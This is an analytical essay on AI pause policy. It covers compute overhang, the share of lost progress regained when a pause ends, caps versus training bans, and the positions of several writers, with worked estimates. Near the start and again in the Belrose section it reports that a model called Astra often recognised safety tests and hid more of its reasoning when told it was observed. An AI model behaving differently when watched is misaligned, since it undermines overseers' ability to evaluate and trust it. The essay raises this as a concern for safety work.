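# Whether an AI pause that ends without an alignment solution leaves the world worse off

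## What a failed pause is, and what it should be compared with

An AI pause halts or limits the development of AI systems more capable than those that already exist. It can bind one company, one country or every developer in the world. Most proposals leave existing systems in use. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments could stop companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, and people would go on using ChatGPT as they do today. Only work at the frontier, the industry's word for the most capable current models, would stop.

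The usual reason for wanting a pause is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody can check its work. It is unsolved even for current models. According to Rodriguez, researchers who ran safety tests on Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, found that it could recognise that it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning once the testers told it that somebody was reading. Good behaviour under those conditions is only weak evidence that a model is aligned.

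Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic case for slowing down, which is that safety work takes time. (He works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes for himself.) At each stage of development, people have to learn how to make the next stage's systems safe before they build them, and they fail if they don't have enough time. AI systems can do much of this research and speed it up, but how much time they have still matters. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that humanity may need to slow down to survive, but opposes slowing down anyway, has adopted a plan to die in the cases where slowing down is necessary.

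The value of extra time depends on when it comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

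By late 2026, discussion of an AI pause had moved beyond online forums. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the count above 1,200 and described a consensus among AI's builders that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Some still slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts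 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Other people want to stop for far longer than weeks. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed stopping frontier training for about ten years, a plan two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei still opposes a full stop, which his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable". None of these people can promise that a pause of any given length will end with alignment solved.

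### Ending without a solution

Some pauses make finding a solution a condition for ending. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* describes a pause that would end only when it was clear how to go some way further with negligible catastrophic risk, and that would begin again before developers went beyond that point. The result might be decades of small advances with stops between them. If people follow the rule and judge the risk correctly, such a pause cannot end before they know how to make the next advance safely.

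A delay-only pause ends before developers know how to align more capable AI systems. They go back to building those systems because the law expires, a new government repeals it, or a rival's progress frightens them into resuming.

A pause that ends without an alignment solution can still produce safety progress, meaning any reduction in the chance that a given level of AI capability ends in catastrophe. Researchers might get better at catching models that deceive their testers, and governments might learn to measure what unreleased models can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, gives an illustrative example in which AI systems automate AI research at full speed and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Strict outside risk assessment lowers that chance to around 40%, which is still appalling, but almost no other policy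 could achieve so large a reduction. A failed pause that achieved a fraction of it would have failed only at its largest aim, which was to solve alignment.

Assuming that a pause produces no safety progress is therefore a much stronger assumption than assuming that it produces no solution. It means that several years of work on current models would do nothing to make the next ones safer. That could happen if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones, but it needs a separate argument, and critics of a pause sometimes assume it without giving one.

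### Four forms of pause

A compute cap limits the computation a developer may use to train one model. Rodriguez describes a version in which the ceiling rises slowly over time, and compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. The more efficient engine stands for algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model of early 2025 rivalled the best American ones, though it reportedly took a fraction of the computing power to train.

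Researchers use the term effective compute for training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a cap limits every training run to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and better methods double algorithmic efficiency every year. After three years, the largest legal run has eight times the effective compute it had at the start. A compute cap therefore slows progress without stopping it. Meanwhile, chip makers keep producing chips, and a developer could use many more of them in a single run as soon as the cap ends.

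A ban on frontier training is stricter. Companies can keep running their existing models but can't train more capable ones. The simplest option from AI Futures Project would require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Companies might still generate training data and store it for later, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The ten-year proposal also restricts hardware, by replacing ordinary AI chips with ones that are of no practical use for training.

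A cap and a ban both need a limit, and where it is set determines who gains. *AI breakout time* (2026) lists several options, including freezing every company at its current level and letting the laggards catch up with the leader but go no further. Letting them catch up eliminates the leader's advantage before the pause ends.

The other two forms differ in whom they bind. When one company or country pauses alone, everyone else carries on. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of this. A developer that is comfortably ahead can "burn a lead", which means slowing down and spending the time on safety for as long as its advantage lasts, which may not be long. A developer with no such advantage can only drop out of the race, and its remaining competitors go on creating the danger that the pause was meant to reduce. However, AI Futures Project expects that an American slowdown would slow China too,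 since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

If all relevant developers pause and nobody cheats, no competitor is left to carry on. Many objections to "a pause" apply to pausing alone or to pausing together, but not to both. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first is an objection to pausing alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi asks Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not.

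Pauses differ in what stops and who stops. A compute cap in one country has so little in common with a worldwide ban on frontier training that we may learn almost nothing about the ban from evidence about the cap.

### The comparison

In a failed pause, developers pause for some years, learn no general way to align much more capable systems, and then resume development. This outcome should be compared with how the same world would have fared without a pause, both at the time development resumes and in the years after that. A successful pause is obviously better than a failed one, so comparing those two would not help a government judge whether trying and failing does damage.

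A failed pause can be compared with no pause at the same calendar date or at the same level of AI capability, and it can look good on one comparison and bad on the other. On the day the pause ends, the world without a pause has more capable AI, with whatever benefits and dangers come with it. But most of the argument about safety concerns what happens as developers pass through a particular level of capability. The paused world reaches that level later, perhaps better prepared and perhaps moving faster. Both comparisons matter, since people waiting for a medicine are affected by how soon it arrives.

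The comparison should also count the safety research that would happen without a pause, when researchers would have more capable models to study. Their time may be most useful late in development, when the available models resemble the dangerous ones, so they do not learn the same from a year of pause as from a year of ordinary development.

The last is a selection effect. If years of concentrated effort end with no solution, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, and it would have been hard without a pause too. Someone who compares the grim situation after a failed pause with the average of all unpaused futures, including those where alignment turns out to be easy, will blame the pause for a difficulty it did not create.

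### Overhang and the recovered share

The best-known worry about what follows a pause is called overhang. People use the word loosely, but Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable "if they wanted to and were allowed to", above all by using more computation in training. One could then measure overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

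An overhang by this definition is not harmful in itself. According to AI Impacts, a pause causes faster progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If a cap holds permanently, what developers could have done without it makes no difference.

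The less obvious condition is whether progress can catch up. The essay illustrates this with a graph of capability (or the size of the largest training run) over time. One line, for the world without a pause, climbs steadily. The other lines are flat during the pause and diverge when it ends. With no catch-up, the line resumes its old slope and permanently trails the original by the full length of the pause. With near-full catch-up, it rises almost vertically until it nearly meets the original line, then follows it. With partial catch-up, it jumps part of the way and then climbs at the old slope. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in the middle but said he did not know where.

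The recovered share, α, puts a number on that middle. It is the part of the progress lost to a pause that developers regain soon after it ends. If a pause costs T years of progress, then

- the jump after resumption is α × T years' worth of progress;
- the lasting delay is (1 − α) × T years.

Suppose a ban holds back four years of progress. If α is 0, there is no jump, and every later milestone arrives four years late. If α is 1, all four years of progress arrive in a rush, and later milestones are not delayed. If α is 0.5, there is a two-year jump and a two-year delay. A compute cap that lets methods keep improving might hold back only two of the four years, and α would then apply to those two. The measure doesn't specify how long "soon" is, which matters a good deal because a jump spread over eighteen months gives people more time to react than one over six weeks.

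In 2023 there were two reasons to doubt that α could be close to 1. A very large training run goes better when the developer has already done one a tenth of the size, so skipping steps makes later runs harder. AI progress also leads to more progress, through revenue, investment and tools that help researchers, and a pause interrupts all of that. For these reasons AI Impacts judged full catch-up unrealistic. The feedback from tools has since become much stronger. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. I don't think this settles the matter either way, because a paused developer forgoes more self-reinforcing progress than it would have in 2023, but it also comes out of the pause with a large automated workforce to do the catching up.

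A failed pause might do harm in three ways. Developers might make up the lost progress in a sudden jump, passing through dangerous levels of capability faster than they would have without the pause. Careful companies or countries might lose their lead to less careful ones. And if the pause ends without either a catastrophe or a solution, fewer people may believe the next warning.

When one company pauses alone, the larger its jump afterwards, the less of its lead it loses. If α is 0, the company falls behind by the whole length of its pause and makes no jump, while if α is near 1, it jumps back to about where it would have been and loses little. AI Impacts pointed out in 2023 that the same fact about how progress works determines both whether an overhang is possible and whether a pause uses up a leader's advantage. Anyone who predicts that a company pausing alone will both lose its full lead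 and make a full-sized jump is counting the same years twice. A compute cap on many companies at once is different, because the laggards can close the gap with the leader while the cap holds, and all of them can jump together when it ends.

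## Three views of a pause that only delays

Almost everyone who writes about failed pauses agrees that a sudden jump in AI capability would be dangerous. They disagree about whether a failed pause would cause one, and about how much a few extra years would be worth even if it did. Some conclude that a failed pause is worse than no pause, while others think it rarely is. A few think the answer depends largely on when the pause begins and how governments design it.

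### A failed pause is worse than no pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued for this view in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay for an online debate about pausing. She assessed the pause that governments would impose if campaigners won, which she expected to be quite different from the one campaigners were asking for. In her view, some countries would stay out, chip makers would keep improving their chips, and the pause would eventually end.

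Belrose thinks alignment can be worked out by trial and error, like other engineering problems. Software has bugs and cars have design flaws, so engineers watch how a product behaves, decide what to change, and try again. She thinks AI developers have an unusual advantage because they can read and alter every number inside a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, while a parent or a dog trainer can only respond to behaviour. The standard training method, gradient descent, works out which way to nudge each number to get a better result. Belrose expects it to remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not improve the model's score.

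The rest of her case depends on this optimism, because a failed pause can be much worse than no pause only if things would have gone fairly well without one. Someone who expects uninterrupted development to end in disaster nine times out of ten will think a failed pause can't make things much worse.

Belrose's next premise is that a pause cuts researchers off from the models they most need to study. In 2023 it would have confined them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or weaker models. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so researchers had little more to learn from it. People could still trick it into saying things its developer had forbidden, but she didn't count that as misalignment, because people can manipulate even the best-intentioned human. She also thought that alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example,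 had turned hard-to-control language models into assistants that were both safer and more useful. A law against capability research would therefore stop a lot of alignment research too.

She expected a pause to bring back the conditions of the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no good models to study and worked mostly on theory. In her judgement, they achieved very little in those years and may have misled themselves and the public.

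Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of a dollar's worth of graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued, a ten-year pause would allow four doublings, making AI systems 16 times faster from better hardware alone, and a twenty-year pause would make them 256 times faster. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all the improved hardware immediately. Lifting it gradually would help, but Belrose pointed out that the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit. Pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

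A rapid rise in capability would damage the feedback that alignment depends on. When each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use the old, well-tested one to help align the new one. After a large jump, the new system may be far smarter than every person and AI checking it, and there may be no second chance to align it. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. On her account, researchers have no stronger models to study during the pause, and afterwards stronger models arrive too fast to study properly.

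Meanwhile, some of the work would move elsewhere. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad. The researchers who care least about safety could take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps working remotely, and governments outside the pause would try to attract investment. Safety researchers in the pausing countries might have to wait for official permission to run experiments. By the time the pause ended, the leading developers might be less careful than those who led before it.

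Belrose later added that she would oppose even a worldwide pause because enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny, a danger Matthew Barnett discussed in the same debate.

Some of these premises describe the AI of 2023 and no longer hold in the same form. As Amodei has pointed out, if a pause began now, researchers could learn far more from the models they have than they could from GPT-4. But Belrose's underlying worry still applies. Research on today's models may miss the worst problems if those problems first appear in models that nobody has built yet.

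Her confidence in gradient descent also looks less well founded. A commenter on her essay objected that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations similar to its training. Astra often notices when it is being tested, which makes this objection more concrete, although noticing a test is very different from plotting against the testers.

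Belrose also expected progress to be gradual if nobody interfered, partly because each increase in training computation brings a smaller improvement than the last. AI systems now do a large share of AI research, so progress without a pause may be much less gradual than she expected. Her estimate of the jump after a pause counted only hardware, and algorithmic progress would make the jump larger.

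Her political premises don't depend on how good the models are. Countries can still stay out of a pause, and governments can still end one in a hurry.

### A pause rarely makes resumption worse

Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on overhang, partly agreed with Belrose in his reply during the debate. But he thought a rapid increase in training computation was less likely than she did, and would be smaller and less harmful if it happened.

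He doubted that developers could use a large stock of computing power all at once. In 2023 they had only recently begun spending more than $10 million on a training run, and he wondered why nobody had spent a billion. He guessed that returns might drop sharply when a developer scales up more than about a hundredfold from the models it has experience with, or that very large groups of chips might be hard to run together. These guesses were about training runs much smaller than today's.

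His next point has held up better. AI progress speeds up further progress, so it would accelerate even without a pause. A jump after a pause should be compared with that acceleration, not with steady progress. A pause still makes a fast rise worse, but by less than it first seems.

Stein-Perlman would also accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He explained that he was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment, and more optimistic that research on current models would help with powerful ones. So the two could agree on how much computing power would build up during a pause and still disagree about whether to pause.

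In a comment on Belrose's essay, another contributor to the debate accused her of offering a false choice between a pause that could not work and a totalitarian world government. The contributor argued that a pause need not start immediately, and that countries have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship.

*Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023 but published later, offers a useful test for whether an overhang does harm. Suppose that without a pause, the final approach to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would take about two years. After a pause, developers have a stock of better chips and methods to work through. If that takes two years or more, alignment researchers get at least as much time with increasingly powerful models as they would have had anyway, plus the pause itself. They lose time only if developers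 get through the stock much faster, in months or perhaps a year. Unlike the recovered share, α, this test accounts for how quickly developers work through the stock.

The author thinks such speed is unlikely. Developers need new chips, data centres, research and trained staff, and many of these have to come one after another. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of them.

However, the result of the test depends on how long one expects the final approach to take without a pause. If it would take five years, and catching up after a pause takes two, researchers lose three years of work with increasingly powerful models. A jump would therefore lose more time under the slow approach Belrose expected than under the fast one expected in *Against argument from overhang risk*.

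Campaigners rely heavily on the claim that demand for chips would fall. Holly Elmore, speaking for the campaign group PauseAI in early 2024, called the overhang objection "pretty overblown" in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. She argued that chip makers would make fewer chips if their biggest customers stopped buying, and would not stockpile them for years. She added that engineers would take other jobs and might never return, and that AI companies might lose much of their funding. Her interviewer suggested that gaming and cryptocurrency mining would keep chips improving, and that better algorithms are useful for almost everything. Elmore replied that there are only so many Pixar films to make, but admitted she didn't know how widely useful the algorithms are. She also cited Heninger (2023), who looked for historical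 cases of overhang in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and concluded there were none.

Commenters on *Against argument from overhang risk* thought demand would hold up much better than this. One of them estimated what a three-year pause would store up:

- three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would buy 64 times as much computation per dollar;
- an equal gain from algorithms would bring the total to 4,096;
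- if companies' willingness to spend doubled every year, that would multiply the total by another eight, to about 32,000.

The hardware figure looks far too high. At Belrose's rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, chips would improve by a factor of about 2.3 in three years, and the total increase would be roughly 1,200-fold. That would still be enormous if developers could use it all at once. The essay's author replied that the estimate left out the main point, that a pause would itself discourage this investment.

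The commenter's more persuasive point was that people would keep using existing models, and companies need chips to run them. This matters more now than in 2023. Most pause proposals would leave current AI on sale, so chip makers would keep a very large market. Another commenter guessed that pausing only the training of the largest models, while all other research continued, would leave 90% of the overhang problem in place. There is no good basis for the exact number, but the reasoning is sound. We can therefore expect falling chip demand to keep the overhang small if a pause halts AI research broadly, but probably not if it only caps the biggest training runs.

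Advocates answer that the pause should be broader. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes Belrose's hardware estimate and calls it a serious concern, though one with strong arguments against it. The group also supports pausing the relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, but admits that algorithms would be harder to police because they are harder to trace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours a long international halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues there proposed a treaty to stop dangerous capability advances, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) develops their idea into a regime that bans training above a set amount of computation and restricts research that would undermine the ban, including work that makes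 AI more capable in general and work on spreading training across many sites. If the restrictions held, little unused capability would build up, and developers would restart from roughly where they had stopped.

MIRI is much less worried about AI development restarting under worse conditions than about it continuing without a pause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. For someone who believes that, a failed pause can make things only slightly worse, and an extra year of life is worth having. Belrose takes the opposite position, that development is fairly safe and a pause could therefore make things much worse.

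PauseAI's other answer, in the April 2026 version of its *FAQ*, is to ban more powerful general AI until people know how to build provably safe systems and have them under democratic control. This answer doesn't help if a later government repeals the ban after four years.

PauseAI accepts much of this. It says that the danger of less safety-minded companies catching up would be "a fair concern" if it were asking for a pause of fixed length. It also accepts that a political compromise might be worse than no pause, for example if only one country stopped or if an international agreement were poorly enforced. It agrees with Belrose about those cases, but they still disagree about how likely they are.

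The advocates' strongest argument is that people would use the time. Elmore complained that critics imagine AI development stopping and restarting with nothing else changing in between. During a pause, governments could pass laws, researchers could make progress on safety, and both could find ways to extend it. She didn't accept that safety research needs ever more capable models, and suspected that companies believe this partly because building those models makes them billions of dollars.

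A reply to the essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* similarly argues that if people pause and then discover they need more advanced AI to make progress on alignment, they can resume and increase capabilities slowly. That is true if somebody controls the restart, but probably nobody does when a pause ends because a rival has broken the agreement.

### It depends on timing and design

Elmore accepts one lesson from the overhang argument, that a pause should begin early enough to leave a margin of safety. If developers are already very close to a dangerous model, modest algorithmic improvements and the chips already in circulation might be enough for someone to build it during the pause. She thinks a pause without targeted enforcement would then be the wrong policy, and that it might be better to monitor the people who are closest to building one.

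The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that in many cases developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) and pause briefly before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths, so waiting means losing many people who might have been saved, even if nobody cheats or races. He uses models to compare this loss with how fast safety work reduces the danger from AI. If a pause produces no safety progress, people die during it and the danger is no lower when it ends.

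Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to support a later one that was needed. A national security exemption could push AI work into the military. And when a pause ended, society might face explosive progress without having had time to get used to weaker systems.

Elmore has a point that an early pause leaves a margin for mistakes and cheating, as does Bostrom that a late one lets researchers examine something close to the system that worries them. But nobody knows exactly at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. A government that waits for the ideal moment to pause might miss it, and one that acts early might use up public patience on models that turn out to be harmless.

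Carlsmith puts more weight on how a pause is designed. He would prefer restraint at every stage of development, with developers required to meet a safety standard before each new step. Officials could adjust the standard as circumstances changed. If secret projects were catching up, for example, it might make sense to approve a step that they would otherwise have delayed. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, after which the "dam breaks" and the race goes on as before. With restraint at every stage, years of stored progress would not become legal to use all at once.

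Carlsmith is also more willing than most advocates to plan for a pause that doesn't last. A halt of several decades would have to survive changes of government in the participating countries, and inspectors would have to find algorithmic research that needs no conspicuous buildings. He thinks that a few years is more realistic, and that the first years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway. So he wants researchers to keep working on real AI systems throughout the pause and to use AI to do much of the research.

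Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects that doing this biologically would take more than a decade. If governments abandoned the pause after four years, the enhanced researchers would not exist yet, and the world would have gained little from the wait. Research on current models is less ambitious, but it can produce something useful every year, so anyone who thinks a pause may end early has a good reason to prefer it.

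Restricting research during a pause keeps the overhang small, but it can also restrict the safety research that makes the pause worthwhile, and better design may not remove this conflict. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident of stopping secret algorithmic work worldwide would be frightening in itself. If research is allowed, rival countries might have to share their most sensitive methods before they could approve each other's next steps. Those methods would probably leak to secret projects and shorten the time a pause could last. A pause in which researchers learn a lot may therefore create a larger overhang and end sooner than one in which they learn little.

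Carlsmith accepts that restraint can backfire in other ways, including by giving ground to authoritarian states or provoking a political backlash. He still thinks even limited or temporary success could make a significant positive difference. He is closer to the advocates than Bostrom is, partly because he gives a lot of weight to future generations, whom Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out.

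### Where the views part

People could move between these views without changing their minds about how dangerous AI is. Someone who shares Belrose's view might support a pause after learning that developers catch up slowly, and a pause campaigner might turn against one after seeing governments agree to a narrow cap with a fixed end date.

| Point of disagreement | Worse than no pause | Rarely worse | Depends on timing and design |
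|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the build-up | Large, because chips keep improving | Small, because demand falls or the pause covers hardware and research too | Small after a broad halt that works, larger after a narrow cap |
| Manner of lifting | Sudden, under pressure from rivals | Gradual, or only once people agree it is safe | Approval of each step can prevent one large jump |
| Effect on the lead | Less careful developers gain ground | A treaty that binds everyone limits the damage | Depends on who joins and how much they must share |
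| Effect on credibility | The pause becomes a culture war | The public is readier to support limits than insiders expected | A pause that comes too early weakens support for the next |
| Value of partial safety progress | Low, because researchers lack stronger models | High, because laws and research remain useful | High if research on capable systems continues, low if it pays off only after decades |

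## How much unused capability builds up

Belrose and her critics disagree partly about the size of the overhang that a pause would leave. Its size depends on how many AI chips there are, how well each one performs, how much a developer will spend on one training run, and how good its training methods are. Some of these keep growing through almost any pause, while others depend on what the pause forbids and how long people expect it to last.

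### Chips and money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) brings together the main growth rates behind AI progress. Most of the team are economists, and Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper puts growth in the world's AI computing power at about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. This growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The average chip must therefore have become about a fifth more powerful in three months, though one quarter's data from one supplier doesn't establish a trend.

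A pause reduces chip sales only by what developers would have bought for the forbidden training. If the pause caps the size of individual training runs, that reduction may be small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A ban on training would reduce sales more, because most of those experiments also involve training.

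Under either policy, demand for chips to run existing models would remain, and AI companies' revenue gives a rough indication of its size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the next three months.

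But demand would probably grow more slowly than before. Some of that revenue came from customers who wanted better models, and a ban would stop the improvements. Running a model of given ability also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better hardware and better methods. Unless people use the models correspondingly more, they will need fewer chips each year. A reasonable guess is twofold growth a year under a ban and something nearer the old rate under a cap.

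The chips might also be less suited to training. Running a model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than computing power. Chip makers who sold only to people running models would have good reason to favor bandwidth even more.

Better chips account for the smaller part of the hardware growth that could add to the build-up. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year, according to figures in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, so three years of improvement would multiply it by 2.2. This would continue through a pause, since anyone running models wants cheap computation. But if total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, buyers must be spending about 2.5 times as much each year. Belrose's estimate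 therefore left out the growth in spending, which is the larger part of hardware growth and the part a pause is more likely to reduce.

The money available for a single training run is harder to predict. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that public data has been scarce since 2024. If that rate and the 3.3-fold rate both hold, AI developers have been putting a growing share of the world's chips into single runs. A pause would stop them from doing so, but they may still become able to afford larger runs. Their revenue would probably rise for a while, but they fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect from future models. Investors would have a reason to keep building data centres if the pause had a known end date, but less reason to stay if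 it were indefinite. Even without a pause, American data centre developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

### How fast training methods improve

A pause affects algorithms less directly than any other input, because researchers can come up with ideas without a data centre. The rate at which algorithms improve is also the least certain number in the calculation.

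Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance fell to about a third each year, which is still the most quoted figure. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of size and data. The estimate covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold reduction a year.

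Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, compares this with later work. A December 2025 Epoch paper put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated progress in several ways. Its main method gave an estimate of sixfold a year, ranging from 2 to 50 across model families. A simpler regression gave 20-fold (7 to 40), and directly comparing pairs of models gave about tenfold, though individual comparisons ranged from 2 to 400. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but he admits it might change from day to day.

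MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated even faster progress. For each level of capability, its author, Aaron Scher, listed the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how quickly the computation needed fell. A weighted average of these rates was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. In replies to comments, Scher preferred the median because a few unusual models affect it less. His overall guess was 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

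These comparisons can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold improvement every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. Ho's essay also notes that the statistical approach assumes every company has equally good methods on a given date. One critic calculated that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

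MIRI measured how quickly developers match a capability that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. They can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using about 3% of the training computation. But distillation doesn't help a developer surpass the best model available. The 16- to 60-fold rates are therefore weak evidence of how much new capability the leading developers would build up during a pause, although the rates matter a great deal to anyone evading one.

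The closest evidence on progress under a compute cap comes from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that methods improved about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size fixed. The contestants could borrow ideas from companies that faced no limit, so progress under a real cap might be slower. But a capped company could use better data, which the contest didn't allow.

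### What builds up under a cap and under a ban

Developers under a compute cap use better methods as they arrive, so those methods offer little further gain when the cap ends. Only the extra computing power remains unused, along with any method that requires runs larger than the cap allows.

Under a ban on frontier training, a developer who finds a better method can only write it down. When a three-year ban ends, three years of better methods and extra chips become usable on the same day. Bostrom worries, as does Carlsmith, that society would have had no time to adapt, and this worry therefore applies more strongly to a ban.

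A worked example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before the pause

- the computation in the largest training run grew fivefold a year;
- algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, so effective compute grew 15-fold.

A cap then holds training computation constant for three years, while algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute grows by 1.5³, or about 3.4x, over that period. On the old trend it would have grown by 15³, or 3,375x, leaving it 1,000 times higher than under the cap.

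How much of the gap developers can close depends on the computing power they could use when the cap ends. If that kept growing fivefold a year, they have 125 times as much as before. This sounds like a small fraction of 1,000, but progress multiplies from year to year, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

α = ln 125 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.7

At the old rate of 15-fold a year, a 125-fold increase equals about 1.8 years of progress arriving at once. If usable computing power had only doubled each year, developers would have 8 times as much, α would be about 0.3, and the jump would equal 0.8 years of progress.

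With a training ban instead of the cap, effective compute doesn't grow during the pause, so the gap is the full 3,375x. When the ban ends, developers can combine 125 times the computing power with methods 3.4 times better, for a jump of about 420x in effective compute.

| Pause and yearly growth in usable compute | Available on lifting | α | Jump, in years of the old trend | Lasting delay, in years |
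|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, 5x | 125x | 0.70 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Cap, 3.3x | 36x | 0.52 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Cap, 2x | 8x | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Ban, 5x | 420x | 0.74 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Ban, 3.3x | 120x | 0.59 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ban, 2x | 27x | 0.41 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

For a given growth in usable computing power, the cap and the ban lead to the same lasting delay. The jump at the end is smaller under the cap because some of the progress has already been made. But the two policies would affect chip sales differently. A ban that halted research might hold growth in computing power to twofold while a cap left it at fivefold, in which case the ban would produce the smaller jump, 27x against 125x. Critics of a ban who assume that chips would keep accumulating at the old rate overlook slower chip sales, one of the ban's main effects.

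Researchers can roughly translate effective compute into capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies about 4.5 extra points for each doubling of training computation. If this held for much larger models, an 8x increase, the smallest in the table, would add about 13 points, and a 125x increase would add about 31. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

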